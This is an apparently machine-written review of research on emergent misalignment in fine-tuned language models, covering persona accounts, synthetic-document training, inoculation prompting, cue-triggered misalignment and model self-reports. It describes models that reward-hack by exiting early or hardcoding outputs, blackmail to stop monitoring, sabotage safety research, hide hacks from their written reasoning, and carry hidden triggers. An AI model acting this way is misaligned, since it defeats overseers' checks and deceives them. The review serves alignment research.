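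Different features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a satire feature increased factual errors. Satirists don't believe the absurd things they recommend, so a misaligned model may state some falsehoods because it is imitating an insincere speaker, not because it believes them.

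### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn this idea into a general account of AI assistants. In their view, training after pretraining refines one of the model's many characters, which they call the Assistant, and every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

In the strictest version of this account, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. After one example the odds are 10 to 99, and after two they are 100 to 99. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would provide it, so the odds don't change, which matches what Betley and colleagues found. Inoculation prompting relies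 on the same reasoning.

Taken literally, the calculation implies that thousands of such examples would make malice practically certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the selected questions. Insecure code is also evidence for other characters, such as a sarcastic one, which might account for part of the gap. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

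Other researchers had found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds will also state that the United States has 38 states, even though nothing in the training data was about the number of states. On the persona account, the bird names are evidence that the Assistant is a character living in the nineteenth century, and its other beliefs follow from that. These beliefs belong to the character, and Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing any beliefs to the underlying model.

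They compare the model to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. The character's words are the same in both cases. A truth probe that tracked the author's knowledge would give different readings in the two cases, but one that tracked the speaker's beliefs would not. Lampinen and colleagues' scripted debate suggests that some probes track the speaker.

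Training could make a model falsely deny knowing something without making it simulate a character who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so a detector that looks for signs of a lying character could find nothing, even though the model can still give the answer as Alice.

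All of this evidence is about character and behaviour. Soligo and colleagues compared directions for misalignment, Wang and colleagues studied features of characters, and Betley and colleagues tested only what models say and do. None of these measurements shows what a misaligned model encodes as true. The available evidence on that question is the truth-probe work of Sturgeon and colleagues and of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues.

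Marks and colleagues also report behaviour that their account doesn't easily cover. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the message as the user, not as the Assistant. In its continuations, the coin came up for the puzzle 88% of the time and for the poisoning 1% of the time. In many variants of this test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Either the Assistant's preferences affect how the model writes other characters, or the training changed something in the model that doesn't belong to any one character.

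### How far the harm travels

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that, after harmful training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The researchers collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Using the original model's activations, they measured each prompt's distance from the average of the training prompts as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with close to zero in models without the harmful training. This suggests that harmful training doesn't simply replace one character with another, since the new character should then appear whatever the topic.

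Single answers are less predictable than this correlation suggests, because the team averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to be harmful. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the team found no link between it and closeness. Zhang and colleagues also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation.

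The format of training data seems to matter as much as its topic. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, and it produced many numbers such as 666 and 911. A new model trained on these sequences, with the instruction removed, gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote entire datasets in other formats, for instance turning bad medical advice into functions that return the same advice. On average, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format, even though the content was the same.

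They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in models trained on different data. Soligo and colleagues had concluded that such directions converge.

| Model | Datasets | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
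| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing that model's own direction made it less misaligned. So the general solution may apply only across ordinary conversation, and training on harmful code may work differently.

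Li and colleagues think their results refute the persona account, partly because a prompt that assigns an evil persona makes a model harmful regardless of distance. Their evidence rules out a complete and permanent change of character, but not a character that appears more readily in familiar surroundings, such as the Hitler persona that Berczi and colleagues tied to a formatting tag. A system prompt is present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning on code mostly provides evidence about how the Assistant behaves when it writes code.

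Small details of the data can also mislead researchers about how persistent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could still move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

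### Model size and overtraining

Training on insecure code doesn't misalign every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with up to 671 billion weights, on insecure code twice each, and trained the same models on secure code for comparison. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about taking a gun and looking for the person after training on insecure code.

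Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned than their counterparts trained on secure code in both runs, and three other models were in one run. Larger models tended to show larger effects (r = 0.67), though this correlation depends heavily on the models with more than 200 billion weights. But when the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. The low rate is therefore specific to insecure code, perhaps partly because code is unlike the test sentences.

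Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment from code to overtraining. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the latest one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the task. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but lowering its learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

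Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would help, because their Qwen models kept getting better at the task after misalignment began. Zhang and colleagues found no better schedule, which seems to support that doubt. However, Zhang's team compared models at a similar training loss, and a model can reliably write insecure code well before its loss stops falling. Early stopping may work by skipping the last part of the fit, where the general solution has its advantage.

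Stopping training early has two limitations. Models trained on medical advice became misaligned when they had learned only about 39% of the task, so stopping early enough to avoid this meant losing much of what the training was meant to teach. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so some of the change had evidently happened before ordinary tests could detect it.

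The team also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. After training on code, 15 runs became either misaligned or less truthful, but only five became both. Either change can therefore occur without the other. TruthfulQA tests only answers, so it can't show whether the less truthful models had come to represent the misconceptions as true.

### Descriptions that don't carry over

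Some training hardly spreads even to closely related questions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they measured how often Llama 3.3 70B abandons a correct answer in each subject when a user objects. When asked for these rates, the model answered 0% for every subject. Across nine such evaluations, models' self-descriptions barely correlated with their behaviour (r = 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well.

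The researchers then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Models trained on overall rates got better at stating overall rates, but not at predicting their behaviour from the test questions. Models trained on single prompts got better at predicting their response to a single prompt, but not at describing their general tendencies. Fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before training.

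Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's response to a prompt is present in its activations while it processes that prompt, so training can link the model's report to that response. How often the model responds a certain way across hundreds of prompts is not present in any single computation, so training can only add that rate as a stored answer. Although these are predictions about the model's own behavior rather than beliefs about the world, the limit resembles the one Slocum and colleagues encountered when they trained models only on paraphrases.

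### The thin-wrapper view

In 2023, Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning typically leaves a model's abilities intact and adds only a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. Later work supports part of this. Marks and colleagues review evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on the assistant built from it, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were new. Researchers have also found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data.

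The wrapper view no longer holds as a general rule. Small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appear to acquire abilities they did not have before. The view was also about abilities, so it is of little use in explaining beliefs. Training on synthetic documents can implant a claim that a model then uses and defends, and harmful training can rotate the truth direction. Existing tools may also underestimate how much fine-tuning adds, because features reused from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

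Researchers have identified only a few new features, and these often concern refusals or responses to false information. Some of the behaviour developers most want to keep may therefore depend on the small part of a model that did not come from pretraining.

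## What survives when the model is trained again

A model usually goes through several rounds of training, and each round can undo part of what an earlier one taught. Later training also tests how deep the earlier changes go, because beliefs affect what one learns from new experience. Someone who thinks a colleague's jokes are friendly will interpret the next joke differently from someone who thinks they are hostile. If training has really changed what a model takes to be true, that change should affect what the model learns from further training.

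### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, but the automatic check for success often has flaws. For example, a model can write a program that exits before any tests run, and the checker may accept it as correct. Researchers call exploiting such flaws reward hacking. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, so reward hacking is another cause of emergent misalignment.

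The most reliable remedy they tested was inoculation prompting, which other researchers had introduced for supervised fine-tuning. Developers use a prompt during training that presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable, then leave it out afterwards. On the persona account, cheating on a test suggests a bad character only if nobody asked for it, so the prompt should let the model learn to cheat without becoming malicious. The remedy may not work everywhere, since Satvik Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and measured no benefit on the models they tested.

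Inoculation prompting also requires control over the later training, and the prompt can make a model start hacking sooner. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether developers could use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to inoculate a model in advance. A model that already believed reward hacking was acceptable might not need the prompt.

### A model that approves of hacking

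Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) describing a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. That is roughly ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for a single fact. One document is a magazine article from 2035 about how the AI industry came to value models that find loopholes. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, again using a rank-64 adapter and a masked tag.

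The model then took belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including debates and instructions to distrust its training. Jose and Stastny added a test in which the model judged hacked solutions, some presented as its own work and some as another model's. On every kind of test, it expressed the implanted view much more often than the original model did. It also spoke more favourably of hacking than the original model did when given one of the inoculation prompts.

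Next came reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The prompt described two hacks: exiting early, and writing the expected outputs directly into the program. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of four hacks the tests and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the hack has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all four hack, they all get 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The models trained on documents began hacking sooner than the others, but this did not give them much more training in hacking, because learning nearly stops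 once every answer is a hack.

The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight are ratings from an automated auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour in 101 scenarios. The other two come from office scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to keep a monitoring system from being introduced, or frame a human colleague to expand its own trading programme.

The five models that learned to hack without first being trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The four that were trained on the documents first scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Only one of the 126 ways to divide these nine scores into groups of four and five gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008. Models trained with an inoculation prompt instead of the documents scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

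Part of this difference existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to 0.9, and mixing in up to 99% ordinary text did not lower it. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and note that critics have called that kind of scenario unrealistic. When that scenario is excluded, the ordinary model's score rose from 0.265 to 0.298 as it learned to hack, and the document-trained model's score rose from 0.298 to 0.432. The second increase is about four times the first, so the documents still made the outcome worse.

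However, learning to hack raised the ordinary model's score very little. The document-trained model's score rose slightly more, by 0.036, after training on problems that could not be hacked. Inoculation therefore had little misalignment to prevent outside the blackmail scenario, so the finding that the documents backfired is better supported than the finding that the prompts worked.

### Adding an association and overriding one

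Training on documents can change what a model later learns from reward hacking. As a positive control, Jose and Stastny generated roughly 19,000 documents describing a world in which models that exploit loopholes also tend to judge actions by their consequences. One is a museum label with an invented correlation of 0.89 between the two traits. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, Llama gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone.

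Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add an association but has trouble overriding an existing one. Reward hacking had no particular connection with consequentialism in the original model, but pretraining had presumably connected it with misalignment. Chloe Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) gives another example of an added association. They trained models on documents linking unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training a model in one trait then brought out the other.

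The distinction resembles Slocum and colleagues' finding that claims are hardest to implant when they contradict what a model knows well. But their least plausible facts usually failed when somebody challenged the model, so the belief tests gave some warning. Jose and Stastny's model passed the same kinds of test but then still learned the wrong lesson.

One reason may be that several of the tests cover the invented world instead of the value of hacking. One published question is whether a standards body has issued a standard on testing AI systems for loopholes, and the tests with debates and hostile prompts reuse questions from the same set. A model could answer these correctly by learning some false history, without changing its judgment about whether hacking is wrong.

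The documents may also have taught a slightly different belief from the one that was needed. In the published examples, the admirable model finds a loophole and tells its developers, whereas during reinforcement learning the model simply exits the program and collects the reward. A model that fully accepted the documents could still count that as misbehaviour. One of the inoculation prompts avoids this problem by instructing the model to hack whenever it can and describing this as aligned behaviour. However, the document-trained model did approve more of its own hacked solutions, so it had evidently extended the belief somewhat beyond openly reported loopholes. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

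Adding and overriding may also be the same kind of change. Suppose a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as a benign one to hack without being asked, while a consequentialist assistant is no more likely to do so than any other. Documents that halve the first ratio leave it at ten, so learning to hack is still strong evidence of malice. If other documents double the second ratio from one to two, hacking becomes evidence of consequentialism. Both sets of documents would have shifted the evidence by a factor of two, but only the second would appear to work.

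This could explain a weak inoculation, but not one that increased misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the connection between hacking and misalignment. That is plausible because text arguing that reward hacking is not a sign of misalignment has to keep mentioning the two together. Penman's models learned claims from documents that emphatically labelled those claims as fiction, and a model might similarly learn the connection without learning that the text denies it.

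An experiment could separate these explanations by using several traits with weak, moderate and strong connections to hacking in the original model. If overriding a connection is hard regardless of its strength, documents denying even a weak connection should fail. If only strength matters, the documents should override weak connections, and stronger connections should require more documents.

The study covers one model and one training environment. Its title calls the implanted beliefs shallow because they did not guide later learning in the expected way. The study did not include truth probes, so it remains unknown whether the model's activations encoded hacking as acceptable before the reinforcement learning and stopped doing so afterwards.

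### Documents as a foundation for safety training

Developers face a similar problem with safety training, which has to last through later training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training was weak because it mostly affected the first few tokens of a reply. Chat models of the time had learned to begin a refusal, but if a user supplied the start of a compliant answer, they often continued it. A little more fine-tuning could also remove the refusals by changing those first tokens. The team's remedy included training models on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals.

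That account concerned refusals in the models of 2023 and 2024. Later researchers wanted models to act on good principles in long conversations and when working as agents, where the outcome doesn't depend on any single opening. Some turned to the stages before assistant training. Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. If so, it might help to give a model good tendencies early by training it on documents in which AI systems behave well.

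Chloe Li and colleagues applied this idea to model specifications, developers' descriptions of how a model should behave. They trained models on documents about the specification before chat fine-tuning, and found that this affected how the fine-tuning generalized. Explaining the reasons for a behaviour could help more than only describing it.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, using a short description of positive traits. They first trained on documents about a Gemini that has these traits, including invented forum threads, emails and research papers. They then trained on chat examples in which the assistant displayed the traits without naming them. Finally, they tested the models in settings unlike the training data, for instance as a therapist whose client keeps pressing it to confirm a delusion, or as an agent that could meet a target by breaking a rule.

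The chat examples improved results on all the alignment tests. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chat examples. The documents were much better than the chat examples at teaching models to list the traits when asked about good principles for an AI. But the team's early models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, so this ability was a poor sign that the training had worked.

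Replacing the ordinary fine-tuning with a form of preference training gave slightly better results only some of the time. Preference training may be why Sturgeon and colleagues' OCT models defended their characters' beliefs so often, but it seems to have made little difference to Gemini's traits.

The team spent weeks without getting good results from the documents, and some attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, as one would expect from Nutter and colleagues' results. The team also used chat examples to teach the model to ask for clarification where appropriate. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask habitually, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

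None of these results shows what happens when later training is unrelated to the traits. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this with compassion for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained models on either about 2,700 documents that link animal welfare to good outcomes or a similar number of question-and-answer examples, and scored the models on 26 questions about animals.

| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
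|---|---|---|
| Before any further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After standard assistant training | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, in a separate test | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents initially had a large advantage over the question-and-answer data, but standard assistant training removed about five sixths of it. The remaining difference was statistically significant, but in the separate test it was no longer significant after 5,000 instruction examples. The documents also contained about 27 times as much text about compassion as the question-and-answer data (5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million), so the initial advantage may have come from quantity as much as from format. Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that documents work at a deeper level of the model than instruction examples do, but the comparison measures only the model's answers. The most interesting sign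 of depth is that the model also became more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and this effect persisted after instruction training.

At a larger scale, the effects of such documents faded further. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics and code, with no safety training that might hide differences between them.

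The three versions still ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions used to write the documents, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The differences were smaller still on questions from a textbook on AI safety. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

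In the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the version trained without them. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did best on one test of concern for people's wellbeing. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document makes alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. Something from the documents lasted, but it probably wasn't a belief about how AI systems behave, since opposite claims had much the same effect.

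Mohammad Omar Khursheed and colleagues (2026) also got no benefit from documents when they tried to prevent the misalignment that can follow from training a model to help with any request. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, adding SDF to chat training based on a written constitution did not improve alignment, and the models with SDF were more likely to misbehave under particular cues.

Differences in the later training probably explain much of the disagreement. Li's team and Google DeepMind followed the documents with examples of the same values in action, so each stage supported the other. In the compassion and OpenAI experiments, the later training was unrelated to the documents, and their effects mostly faded. Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning rewarded behaviour that the model already associated with misalignment, and the documents made the results worse. Documents may therefore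 be better at shaping how a model interprets related training than at preserving a tendency through unrelated training.

Developers could also teach good behaviour in the reinforcement learning itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Alignment improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. However, withstanding a hostile user differs from surviving another round of training, as Jose and Stastny's model illustrates.

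### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

The effects of harmful training can also appear to fade when they haven't. Dubiński and colleagues found models that gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions but became misaligned when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

In the simplest case, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

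The team also tested common ways of preventing misalignment from insecure code. The cue in the first three rows was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
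| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the last row, the cue was a statement that the answer was for a class. Betley and colleagues had found no misalignment after this training and attributed that to the innocent purpose of the requests. They may still be partly right, since the rate is much lower than in the mixed datasets and GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

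When ordinary chats were mixed into the training data, the cue still brought out misalignment in more than a fifth of answers. When the ordinary chats came afterwards, the rate with the cue was 0.41%, or at most about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so a trace remained. But benign retraining seems to have removed nearly all of the misalignment, whereas mixing mostly confined it to certain contexts. One possible reason is that a mixed dataset rewards the model for telling the two kinds of example apart, while retraining uses only benign examples.

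Inoculation prompts can become cues for misaligned behavior. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling the model a "malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well without a prompt but became misaligned under some other prompts, including one that described it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code became misaligned under that prompt.

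In another experiment, they inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never identified as Hitler, while models without the inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the inoculated models identified as Hitler nearly every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in many cases. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better. Still, a model that responds the same way to an instruction and its opposite has probably learned to react to the wording rather than to what the prompt permits.

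Most of these models learned from answers that another model or a person had written. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which might make inoculation safer. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written under the inoculation prompt. Similar and opposite prompts no longer caused misalignment, but the original prompt still did in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Jose and Stastny tested their inoculation prompts with a general audit and two office scenarios, which might miss this kind of misalignment.

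Training on benign data isn't always a safe remedy either. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained models only on examples of good behaviour, then tested them in situations where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. Checking each training example for harm would not have revealed the problem.

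All of these results concern behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues' probes could show whether the cue also changes what a model represents as true. Suppose they were applied to a model trained on the mixed data. If they scored atrocity denial as false in ordinary conversation but closer to true under the coding prompt, the model's beliefs would depend on context, as its behaviour does. If the scores were equally high in both, ordinary chat would have changed the model's answers but left its altered beliefs in place.

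### What models report about themselves

Researchers can also track a model's alignment through later training by asking the model to describe itself. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they asked the models to assess their own harmfulness in several ways. In one version, the model had to reply in German if it was harmless and in French if it was harmful.

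The models' average self-rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the retraining. None of the training data described the models as harmful or harmless. Across all 15 versions, the self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with a measure of how harmful the models' worst answers were.

Models' self-descriptions seemed to match their behaviour much better in the retraining experiments than in Blandfort and Pawar's study, which found almost no relationship between the two. But the retraining experiments compared models before and after drastic changes in character, which are easier to detect than differences between tasks. A model that has taken on a villain's role might also call itself harmful because that fits the role, without any access to its own tendencies.

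The self-ratings would be most useful for checking whether retraining had worked, but they were least reliable there. The two smaller models often remained more harmful than the originals after retraining, even though their self-ratings had already fallen. A developer who relied on the ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

Written reasoning can similarly diverge from behaviour when training puts pressure on it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate how training affects written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not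 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model discussed hacking about as often throughout, so direct pressure on the reasoning likely caused the drop. Even at the end of the first run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, so someone reading the reasoning would still have caught most of them. But anyone who judged the training by how often the model discussed hacking would have seen a large improvement while the hacking was getting worse.
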